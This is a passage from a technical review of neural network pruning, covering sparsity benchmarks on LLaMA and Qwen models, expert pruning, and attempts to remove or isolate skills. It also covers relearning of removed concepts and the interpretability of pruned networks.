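| 70% | 69.91 | 26.02 | 7.72 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 9,313 | 1,514 | 13.18 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | about 14,000 | 5,619 | 20.52 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | about 640,000 | no valid result | 50.40 | 35.53 | 19.67 |

At 70% sparsity, the retrained models are close to BEST however the weights were chosen, and the one-shot models are far behind. So the earlier limit on pruning came mostly from methods that used little compute. SparseGPT took a quarter of an hour on one GPU to reach 95% sparsity, while BEST took about ten hours on four. At higher sparsity, pruning gradually matters too. When Jang and colleagues pruned in one step instead, with the same score and the same amount of training, perplexity was only 0.01 higher than with gradual pruning at 70% sparsity, but 8.68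 higher at 99%.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, had already argued that the wall came from pruning layer by layer. Small errors in each layer add up across the network. The method also forces every layer to imitate the original one, although the best sparse network might work differently, and a close imitation of each layer isn't the same thing as good predictions. Their own method, ELSA, works on the model's actual loss f. It keeps two copies of the weights: x, which trains normally, and z, which can have only k nonzero weights. A third set of numbers, u, records how far the copies have disagreed. ELSA repeats three steps:

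1. Train x to reduce f(x) + (λ/2)‖x − z + u‖².
2. Set z to x + u, keeping only the k entries that matter most for the loss.
3. Add x − z to u.

The penalty in the first step pulls the two copies together, and u strengthens the pull wherever they continue to differ. At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 26.97 when pruned with ELSA, compared with 249 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

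BEST outperforms ELSA partly because it trained on more tokens, 524 million compared with ELSA's 67 million. When Jang and colleagues limited BEST to ELSA's training budget and text, its perplexity at 90% sparsity was 18.84, still clearly better than ELSA's.

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a newer method, ETAPS. It also prunes step by step but trains only a small fraction of the weights, so it needs one GPU where ELSA needs four. With 67 million tokens, ETAPS reached a perplexity of 20.98 at 90% sparsity and 28.56 at 95%. BEST reached 18.84 and 24.34 with the same amount of text, although nobody has compared the two directly. For now, ETAPS's main advantage seems to be its lower computing requirements, which allowed Randrianantenaina and colleagues to prune models with up to 70 billion weights.

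### Still not lossless

BEST's perplexity of 11.60 at 90% sparsity corresponds to a loss of 2.45, up from 1.70. The typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) is one divided by the perplexity, so it falls from 18% to 9%. It has already fallen to 13% at 70% sparsity.

The damage is easier to see in multiple-choice tests. Unpruned LLaMA-2-7B averages 59.7% on seven of them, where guessing would average about 36%. With BEST, the score is 52.1% at 70% sparsity, 42.3% at 90% and 37.8% at 99%. The model keeps about two thirds of its advantage over guessing at 70% sparsity and little more than a quarter at 90%. At 99%, it keeps almost none, even though its perplexity of 19.67 looks good compared with the one-shot results.

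Pruning hurts performance even more on tasks that require the model to write out an answer. Qwen3-8B-Base, a model from Alibaba, solves 87.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. After BEST removed 70% of its weights, it solved 28.1%, and at 90% it solved 2.4%. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and the model has to calculate her pay for 45 hours. At 70% sparsity, it correctly calculates the overtime rate of $12 but adds it once instead of five times. At 95%, it just repeats pieces of the question.

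### Compared with small dense models

A small model can be made by pruning a larger one or by training a small one directly. Jang and colleagues compared pairs of models with about the same number of nonzero weights, and the pruned model did slightly better in both pairs. OPT-1.3B, pruned to 90.5% sparsity, had a perplexity of 25.23, compared with 27.60 for the dense OPT-125M. Qwen2.5-1.5B, pruned to 67% sparsity, had a perplexity of 12.03, compared with 12.87 for the dense Qwen2.5-0.5B.

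Heavily pruning a large model can give a worse result than using a much smaller dense one. Qwen2.5-32B still has about 1.6 billion nonzero weights after BEST prunes it to 95% sparsity, but its perplexity is 12.98, slightly worse than that of the dense model with half a billion weights. ETAPS pruned LLaMA-2-70B to about 7 billion nonzero weights, which gave a perplexity of 11.69, more than twice that of the dense LLaMA-2-7B.

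The models in these comparisons didn't get equal training, though. LLaMA-2-7B trained on about two trillion tokens at its final size, while the pruned 70B model had 67 million tokens to adapt. With much more recovery training, the large pruned models might catch up.

Pruning LLaMA-2-7B to 95% sparsity reduces the memory it needs from 13.6 GB to 2.19 GB. This is a factor of about six rather than twenty, partly because the program also has to store the positions of the remaining weights.

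### How much of the original network is left?

Recovery training makes pruning much more useful for compression, but it makes the result harder to interpret. Immediately after magnitude pruning to 70%, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of about 44,000, which is worse than treating all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely. Pruning the same model with SparseGPT gave a perplexity of 26. After retraining, the two versions had perplexities of 7.72 and 7.74.

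Magnitude pruning and SparseGPT use different rules and left the model in very different states, but retraining made the results almost equally good. Retraining makes the surviving network partly a new one, so if a subset of the weights works well afterward, we can't conclude that the original network relied on that subset. The retrained network's success shows that 30% of the connections are enough to do the task about that well, but it is much weaker evidence of how the original network stored its concepts.

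BEST's 524 million tokens are about 0.03% of the text that LLaMA-2-7B was originally trained on, so most of what the pruned model can do must still come from the original weights.

One-shot pruning with Wanda gives stronger evidence about the original network, because every surviving weight keeps its value. If the pruned model still works, the original must already have contained a sparser network that could do the same job. But pruning this way only works up to around 50% or 60% sparsity.

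ETAPS is somewhere in between. It freezes the original weights and trains adjustments to a limited number of them, about 80 million for LLaMA-2-7B. At 90% sparsity, roughly 650 million weights remain, so about seven in eight of those still have their original values. But even an unchanged weight may have a new role, because the units it connects now receive different inputs.

### Rare examples and forgotten facts

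Average scores can also hide which inputs a pruned network fails on. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers with very different numbers of weights can have similar overall accuracy but behave very differently on a small subset of images. Pruning also affected some classes more than others. We would expect this from the second-order score, which is low for weights that serve only a rare concept, such as lighthouses.

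Facts are a similar case for language models, since most facts are relevant to very little text. Jin and colleagues separated a model's ability to remember facts from its ability to use information in the prompt. For example, they asked who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*, either with no help or with a passage that names Jack Higgins as the author. They pruned four models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT and looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy fell by no more than 5% of its original value:

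| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Answer from memory (two sets of questions) | 30% and 40% |
| Answer with a helpful passage in the prompt (two sets) | 50% and 60% |
| Answer from a passage that contradicts the real fact | 70% |
| Learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |

As a control, the third task puts a made-up answer in the passage, so the model can succeed only by reading it. When the passage contains the true answer, the model may be remembering that answer instead. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared large dense models with smaller ones, so remembering facts seems to take many weights, whether a model has been pruned or was small to begin with.

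A pruned network may still store a fact even when it answers a question about it wrongly. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and then asked it questions in nine languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. They then looked at the questions that the original model could answer both in its own words and by choosing from four options. For 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could still choose the right option but could no longer give the answer in its own words.

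In these cases, the first token of the right answer was typically still the third or fourth most likely. Across all nine languages, pruning reduced the model's accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and counted a question as solved if any answer was right, pruning hardly changed the share solved, which went from 57.0% to 56.3%. Giving the model one worked example in the prompt also closed most of the gap in Swahili.

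Ten attempts do make lucky guesses more likely, and some of the failures are debatable. For example, the original model answers "Around 1427" when asked when the Azores were discovered. The pruned model's answer, "the 15th century", counts as wrong although it is only less precise. The facts may also be more thoroughly lost in some languages. With ten attempts, the pruned model correctly answered 59% of the questions it had first got wrong in Swahili, but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu.

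These results suggest that Jin and colleagues' limit of 30% or 40% for answering from memory is partly a limit on retrieving facts the model still stores. Moderate pruning can weaken a fact just enough that the model gives a different answer. For someone using the model normally, this has the same effect as losing the fact.

### Reasoning that doesn't stop

Pruning a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, can make it both less accurate and slower. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, fell from 93.6% to 74.4%, and the time it took to complete the test rose from 23 minutes to 135.

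The calibration text was a large part of the problem. Lucas and colleagues had used ordinary web pages, but a reasoning model mostly processes text it has written itself, and a weight that hardly matters for web pages may matter a great deal for algebra. When they added the model's own chains of thought to the calibration data, accuracy at the same sparsity was 90.0% and the test took 35 minutes.

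Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, looked at how such models fail. They took MATH-500 problems that the original 7-billion-weight model had solved and compared two levels of sparsity:

| Sparsity | Still correct | Finished with a wrong answer | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 5.4% | 16.8% |

In nearly all the additional failures, the model reached the 16,384-token limit before finishing. At 60% sparsity, 41% of the unfinished chains of thought on MATH-500 already contained the correct answer, usually within the first seventh of the text. The models often then repeated themselves. On a harder set of problems, a repeated paragraph was followed by another repeated paragraph 33% of the time in the pruned models, compared with 3% in the original model.

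When Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned model the original model's chains of thought up to the point where the original had stopped, it still assigned a probability of over 90% to stopping there. At 70% sparsity this probability fell to about 4%, so heavier pruning also damages the model's ability to identify where to stop. They also found a direction in the model's activations that separates continuations that finish from those that loop. Adding this direction while the model ran made it finish more often and improved its accuracy, without changing the weights.

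Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models* that pruned models reason for longer than they need to about problems they can still solve, but that their reasoning is incomplete on problems they can no longer solve.

### Removing whole experts

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token x. The output is

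y = Σ gⱼ(x) Eⱼ(x)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, Eⱼ(x) is the output of expert j and gⱼ(x) is how strongly the router weights it. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. It computes with only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time, but has to keep all of them in memory. Deleting experts would save memory, if the model can do without them.

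In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) choose which experts to delete by scoring each one on the average size of gⱼ(x)Eⱼ(x) over only the tokens that use it. An expert that contributes strongly to one token in a thousand therefore keeps a high score. They compared this method, REAP, with the more obvious one of deleting the experts that the router chooses least often. When they deleted half the experts of Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, its average score on programming tests fell from 0.636 to 0.619 with REAP and to 0.010 with the other method.

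Lasby and colleagues got this almost lossless result after calibrating the method on code and on examples of using software tools. The same model's average on general multiple-choice tests fell from 0.750 to 0.692. Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion weights, lost less than one point on programming and almost 14 on multiple choice. When they calibrated on general web text instead, programming ability collapsed, and several pruned models got nothing right.

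Deleting experts may also harm knowledge more than reasoning because it reduces a model's total number of weights but not the number it uses per token. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) reports that performance on world-knowledge tests depends on the total, while performance on reasoning tests depends more on the number used per token.

Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. In a typical layer, every expert was active at least once. The half of the experts that mattered most for code received 81.3% of the routing weight on code, while the half that mattered most for Wikipedia text received only 38.0% of it. Together, the two halves covered 198 of the 256 experts. A model pruned for one subject can therefore be much smaller, but one that has to handle both needs most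 of its experts.

The type of output matters as well as the subject. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) tested REAP on five tasks from Hostinger, a web-hosting company. After REAP removed half of its experts, a version of Qwen3-30B kept 99.1% of its average score on tasks such as sorting products into categories, but only 70.3% on writing domain descriptions and marketing emails. Many of the failed emails had the wrong format or never ended. The score for sorting products also fell by 6.7 points, but a gain of 4.2 points on finding brand names offset this in the 99.1% average. The original model had too often answered that there was no brand name.

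Whole experts may be too coarse a unit to prune. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons inside the experts by how much they contribute to the output on texts from different domains, such as medicine, mathematics and code, and took the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15–24%. The neurons for a domain tended to cluster in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other domains. Deleting an expert because it is unimportant for code may therefore remove some of the neurons for medicine.

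*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) instead describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as handling patent and legal citations or continuing sentences after words like "and" and "or". The two accounts are partly compatible, since a narrow task such as continuing a sentence after "and" comes up in every domain.

Zhou and colleagues also used their ranking to prune neurons across experts, taking several domains into account. With a quarter of the neurons removed, six models kept 91–98% of their original performance on average. On one of them, GLM-4.7-Flash, the average score over eleven tasks was 2.91 points higher than with REAP.

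## Can pruning keep or remove a single skill?

If each skill had its own units, an engineer could keep one skill by deleting every other unit, or remove it by deleting only that skill's units. Zhou and colleagues' results on mixtures of experts make this seem possible, since the neurons that contribute most to medicine, mathematics and code overlap only partly. But a skill may survive the loss of the neurons that contribute most to it. To test this, researchers prune the network, check which skills still work, and then train it a little more to see which ones come back.

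### Two combinations of skills in one network

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) designed a task, compositional multitask sparse parity, for which they know exactly which skills a network needs. The input is a string of zeros and ones that starts with control bits, each with its own set of task bits. The network has to work out the parity of the task bits whose control bit is 1. Parity is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

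A small version has three control bits with three task bits each. If the task bits are 101, 110 and 001, the answers are:

| Control bits that are on | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 110 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 101 110 001 | 5 | 1 |

The last answer is also the parity of the three answers above it, so a network that has learned the simple skills needs only one more step to combine them. Learning the combination directly is much harder. In a version with four control bits and four task bits each, Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the simple skills and the combination together, and 27 learned the combination. When they trained 40 networks on the combination alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. If real skills build on each other like this, anyone who wants a narrow model may have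 to train a broad one and cut it down. However, Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is contrived and that many narrow systems learn well from narrow data.

The pruning experiments used networks with two hidden layers and a version of the task with six control bits. The networks learned all six simple skills and two combinations, {0,1,2} and {3,4,5}. The two combinations use different task bits, so the task doesn't require them to share neurons.

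### Pruning for one combination

Michaud and colleagues tried to keep {0,1,2} and lose {3,4,5}. They gave each hidden neuron g an ablation score:

s_g = |L(θ) − L(θ without g)|

Here L is the average loss on examples of {0,1,2} and θ stands for all the weights. If the loss is 0.10 with the neuron and 0.45 without it, the score is 0.35. They then pruned greedily, ranking all the neurons once and deleting the lowest-scoring ones first. As with other single ablations, the score can be misleadingly low when neurons are redundant, so greedy pruning may delete two neurons that do the same job.

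Accuracy on {0,1,2} fell quickly as Michaud and colleagues pruned neurons. They then trained the pruned networks on {0,1,2} for another 1,000 steps, too few to learn this combination from scratch. In networks whose accuracy recovered, some of the original mechanism must have survived the pruning.

Next, they pruned as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover 98% accuracy on {0,1,2}. They could often recover some performance on {3,4,5} too, even though they had ignored {3,4,5} when choosing which neurons to prune. The two combinations may share neurons, or {3,4,5} may be spread so widely that enough of it survives pruning. At least some sharing is likely, since some neurons had high ablation scores for skills from both combinations.

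Entanglement varied a lot between networks with different random starting weights. In some networks, pruning for {0,1,2} removed {3,4,5} so thoroughly that retraining didn't bring it back. We therefore can't tell from one trained network whether two skills are separable in general. Superposition may cause some entanglement, but the random starting weights can too.

### Making the skills separable

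Michaud and colleagues got better results by training the network further with a group-lasso penalty before pruning it. The training minimises

L(θ) + λ Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

where the inner sum runs over the weights of neuron g and the outer sum over all neurons. Four weights of 1 cost √4 = 2 if they belong to the same neuron, but 4 if they belong to four different neurons. An ordinary L1 penalty would be 4 in both cases. Group lasso therefore rewards the network for emptying whole neurons, which an engineer can then delete.

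After 10,000 steps of this training on {0,1,2}, with λ = 0.001, Michaud and colleagues could prune more neurons without losing the combination. They couldn't recover {3,4,5} at any level of sparsity.

The extra training included no examples of {3,4,5}, so nothing stopped the group lasso penalty from shrinking the weights that only this combination needed towards zero. The result is good evidence that training can make a skill fit into a few neurons. But it doesn't reveal a boundary that already existed between the skills, and we can infer little from it about where the skill was in the original network.

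### Pruning compared with starting again

An engineer who wants a small, narrow model could also train it from scratch or distil it from a large model. Michaud and colleagues compared these options for recognising only the even digits in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and was 98.7% accurate. The small networks had to reach 97% accuracy.

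For a given number of neurons, pruning needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. It also produced smaller networks, since the other two methods couldn't reliably reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The best approach was often to prune quickly to the target size, even if accuracy collapsed, and then retrain.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to predict Python code. Besides neurons, they removed dimensions of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. They compared the results with models of nine sizes trained from scratch or distilled from a model with 8 billion weights. Given the same size and amount of Python text, the pruned models reached a much lower loss. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative because they didn't tune the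 training settings for each size. The pruned models also started with what the original had already learned, while the others started from random weights. The comparison is therefore most useful to someone who already has a general model.

Pruning randomly chosen components worked almost as well as pruning by importance. In one test, Michaud and colleagues removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions. After 5,365 steps of recovery training, the model was back to its original loss of about 1.3, and a model with randomly chosen deletions had a loss of 1.301.

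This suggests that the model has no clear division between Python neurons and other neurons, or at least none that could be found with this ranking. But the ranking was poor for some components because Michaud and colleagues estimated the ablation scores from gradients instead of measuring them. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the true scores for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions, so the choice of dimensions was close to random. Recovery training can also hide differences between pruning methods, as it did for LLaMA-2-7B at 70% sparsity.

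The experiment also did not test what the pruned language models could still do outside Python. It is evidence that pruning can keep a skill efficiently, but not that pruning removes other skills.

### Cutting out mathematics

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to remove a model's maths skill and leave its other skills intact. They used Wanda's score to find the weights that matter most for maths problems, then excluded any that were also among the most important for reading comprehension or general knowledge. The remaining maths weights made up between 1.5% and 1.8% of all the weights in a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights.

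Setting these weights to zero destroyed the model's performance on the GSM8K maths questions. Its scores on the other two tests fell about as much as when Christ and colleagues deleted the same number of random weights. When they deleted all the top maths weights, the other skills collapsed too. Many of the weights that maths needs are therefore shared with other tasks, but a small remainder is specific enough that deleting it disables maths alone.

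These weights were spread almost evenly over the model's layers, so a skill can depend on a small share of the weights without being confined to one part of the model. The weights also may not contain the whole skill. A GSM8K answer requires several correct steps in a row, so damaging one step can spoil the answer. The reading and knowledge tests are multiple choice, which pruned models usually handle better than writing out an answer. However, the results were similar on several other tests of maths and language.

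In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they ablated the 0.1% of MLP neurons that seemed most important. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

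The average combines domains with very different results. Formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and about two thirds of the comparisons within a domain, and its accuracy fell by 32.0%. Ablating the top neurons for one social reasoning task lowered accuracy by only 7.9% on other social tasks and 2.0% on tasks in other domains, so the model kept most of its ability on other social tasks. These results support partial specialisation, but they don't show whether a disabled skill would return with training.

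### Removed concepts come back

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tried to remove the concept of place names from small language models they had trained to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked neurons by their average activation on place names minus their average activation on other words. They then pruned the top half of all the neurons in each model and retrained what was left.

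The table gives the models' F1 scores for all types of name. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the names and labels few other words as names. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, top place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, top place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
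| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

In one DistilBERT run, deleting neurons lowered the score for place names alone from 0.959 to 0.049, but two epochs of training brought it back to 0.941. Other neurons could clearly handle place names too.

The concept also moved between layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of the neurons that respond strongly to place names, at 22.1% after adjusting for the number of neurons in each layer. After retraining, its share was 9.0%, while layer 4's had risen from 13.5% to 20.1%. In GPT-2, the concept became more evenly spread across the layers.

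Neurons that took over the concept often already responded to something similar. One DistilBERT neuron at first responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and after eight it again responded strongly to "Bronze". It had become more polysemantic by adding place names to its earlier role. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is only a tendency.

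The method wasn't very selective. Pruning half the neurons for place names ruined DistilBERT's ability to recognise any kind of name, and so did pruning for names of people. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the supposed place-name neurons. We would expect the opposite if the ranking had found the neurons the model relied on most.

The speed of recovery is hard to interpret too. Lo and colleagues had trained the models on the task for only three epochs, so two epochs of retraining isn't especially fast. DistilGPT2 even ended up better than before pruning, probably because it hadn't finished learning. To tell whether anything specific to place names survived, we would need to know how quickly a similar model learns them for the first time.

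### Leftover knowledge or fresh learning?

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, made this comparison with models that predict chess moves. Some models read games that included replies to check but received no training signal for predicting them. When Marosi and Antal added this signal, the best-trained models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needs, or 3–8% counting the steps that restarted the training program. A model that has never been trained on a skill can therefore learn it very quickly, because it has already learned so much else about chess.

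Other models had learned to reply to check and then lost the skill, either because the training signal stopped or because Marosi and Antal trained them to unlearn it. The models that had never had the skill needed 5–20 times as much data as these to reach the same level. So both general knowledge and traces of the old skill speed up relearning. In language models with 300 million weights, having once learned subject–verb agreement helped less, and sometimes not at all.

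A skill returning without any examples of it is a stronger sign of leftover knowledge. When training resumed with no signal for how to reply to check, the chess models that had unlearned this skill by gradient ascent (training that increases the loss) recovered most of it within 12 steps, while the models that had never had it hardly changed.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, saw the same effect in two-layer networks small enough that the concepts can be read directly from the weights. They used gradient ascent to make a network stop detecting one combination of inputs, and the weights barely changed. Training the network on other combinations restored the lost detection in 46% of cases within 60 epochs. The weights moved almost exactly along the line of the earlier change, which Kodama and colleagues interpret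 as the network returning to its original code. When they instead trained a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the missing combination, training on unrelated data never restored the detection.

Pruning differs from this kind of unlearning because deleted weights can't return to their old values. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that after training corrupted a language model's number-comparison mechanism, the mechanism re-formed in the same attention heads, the parts of an attention block that work in parallel. Those heads were still in the model, but in Lo and colleagues' experiment the original neurons were gone, so others had to take over.

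Leftover traces may also be far from the layers where a concept is easiest to see. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models trained first on German and then on French. They relearned German faster than models never trained on it, but lost this advantage when researchers replaced their earliest layers.

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove a small language model's ability to make false statements on request. He ablated the SAE directions most active on false statements, trained the model on false statements again, and repeated this ten times. The ability came back every time, while perplexity on ordinary text rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that the ability is distributed and entangled with general language skills. But each round of retraining taught the model the ability again, and perplexity rose mainly during those rounds, so this narrow training may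 have caused much of the damage. Kapelko also did not compare these results with ablating random directions.

### Giving a skill its own units

If a trained network doesn't keep a skill in one place, engineers can try to train a new one that does. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for biology.

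When training on articles labelled as biology, Shilov and colleagues updated only the weights of the reserved units. For some of the other articles, they switched those units off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model as usual on the remaining articles. After training, they deleted the reserved units.

They then retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model:

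| How the model lost biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 50 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 |
| Deleting the reserved units | 350 |

By this measure, deleting the reserved units worked as well as never training the model on biology or the subjects closest to it. The method also worked when some labels were missing. In a smaller model meant to lose Spanish, the rest of the model learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from about a million. Once the reserved units had begun to specialise, unlabelled Spanish text also changed mostly those units.

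Because of the separation, the Wikipedia model needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Its slightly worse general performance may explain part of the slow relearning. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes another way to tie a concept to chosen dimensions and prune them later, but warns that the concept will probably leave a detectable trace in the remaining dimensions.

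## Is a pruned network easier to understand?

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits (2025)* reports that networks trained with few weights from the start have substantially simpler circuits, which gives some support to the idea that fewer parts should mean a simpler computation. Pruning an ordinary network after training takes less compute, but it may not have the same effect.

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) describes three possibilities. Pruning may make a network easier to interpret by removing superfluous weights that obscure a simple function. It may make the network harder to interpret by forcing it to squeeze its concepts into fewer weights. Or it may make no difference to interpretability until the network starts to lose accuracy.

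### Units that still match a concept

Frankle and Bau used network dissection to count the units in ResNet-50 that matched a labelled concept as they pruned the network. They repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training and trained the network again. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights remained and accuracy was as high as before. Of the 2,048 units in the last group of layers, about as many matched a concept as before pruning. With further pruning, accuracy and the number of matching units began to fall together, which supports the third possibility.

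After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that had matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those matched the same one. So over half of the units that originally matched a concept kept it, even though the network had learned its task almost from scratch. Retraining an unpruned network from the same early weights might also change some units' concepts, so we can't tell how many of the changes came from pruning.

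von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned another image classifier, GoogLeNet, in several ways. They used an automatic score that compares new images with images that strongly or weakly activate a unit, much like the test that Colin and colleagues gave to people. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, which isn't significant.

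Some networks got high interpretability scores even though they were right only 0.1% of the time, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A network whose units respond to plain colours would be easy to read unit by unit but would recognise almost nothing. A high score therefore doesn't mean anyone understands how the network reaches correct answers.

### Modules in the weights

A network might also be easier to understand if its units formed separate groups, because a researcher could then study one group at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which two units have a strong link if the weight between them is large. An algorithm divides the units into clusters X₁ to X_k and looks for a division with a low normalised cut:

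n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total size of the weights that lead out of cluster i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total size of all the weights attached to its units. If vol(Xᵢ) is 100 and W(Xᵢ, rest) is 40, the cluster contributes 0.4.

Any uneven set of weights produces some clusters, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again. In networks without convolutions, pruning to 90% sparsity lowered the n-cut, and the pruned networks often had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies. But in small convolutional networks, pruning gave no advantage over shuffled copies. Even without pruning, large image classifiers trained on ImageNet were more clustered than their shuffled copies.

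The differences can be small even when they are statistically clear. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), gives an average n-cut of 1.88 for pruned networks that classify clothes, when divided into four clusters. This means that, on average, 47% of a cluster's weight led out of it, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. The paper describes these networks as "still rather monolithic".

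The comparison with shuffled copies matters because removing most of the links from a graph makes it easier to divide, whether or not the network has learned anything. Networks trained on random images with random labels learned nothing, but pruning still lowered their n-cut from 2.34 to 2.09, close to the shuffled copies' 2.08.

### Heat maps and extracted concepts

Another way to interpret an image classifier is with a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most affect its answer. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned and retrained a ResNet-18 that recognises ten kinds of object. Its accuracy fell only from 84.2% without pruning to 84.0% at 70% sparsity.

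They tested two kinds of map. The simpler one uses the gradient of the answer with respect to each pixel, and the other uses integrated gradients, starting from a blank image. To measure faithfulness, they removed each map's highest-ranked pixels and checked how fast the network's accuracy fell. The simple maps did best at about 20% sparsity, while integrated gradients improved most at 50–70%. But by eye, both looked sharpest up to about 30%, and background noise returned at higher sparsity.

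Suwal and colleagues also extracted ten concepts for the class "parachute" by factorising the network's activations on small crops of images. In the original network, the most important concept was brightly coloured canopies against a blue sky. Light pruning mostly preserved such concepts. From 30% sparsity they began to mix with water scenes and folds of fabric, and at 70% most concepts combined unrelated things, such as textures and text. This fits the idea that a smaller network has to merge concepts, but the evidence is a visual judgement of only one class.

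In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025), light pruning again helped some networks. Cassano and colleagues measured the share of a map's total relevance that falls inside the object's outline. This share and accuracy both improved at 15% sparsity in ResNet18 and at 25.8% in ResNet50, but the vision transformer ViT-B/32 had no such "sweet spot". They also describe an earlier study, *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (2023), in which the relevant pixels moved from the object to the background as sparsity increased.

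In the convolutional networks, the maps' scores stayed stable or rose while accuracy fell. One example suggests why. The unpruned ResNet50 misclassified a tench as a sturgeon, and as the network was pruned, its prediction changed to a chameleon and then a Komodo dragon. The maps increasingly emphasised the texture of the scales. The scales are inside the fish's outline, so a map can score well for highlighting them even when the scales lead the network to the wrong answer.

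### Old tools on a pruned language model

Researchers who have already trained an SAE on a language model may want to keep using it after pruning. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, calculated when this should work. If pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW and the layer's input is x, they measure the disturbance by

ε² = average of ‖ΔW x‖²

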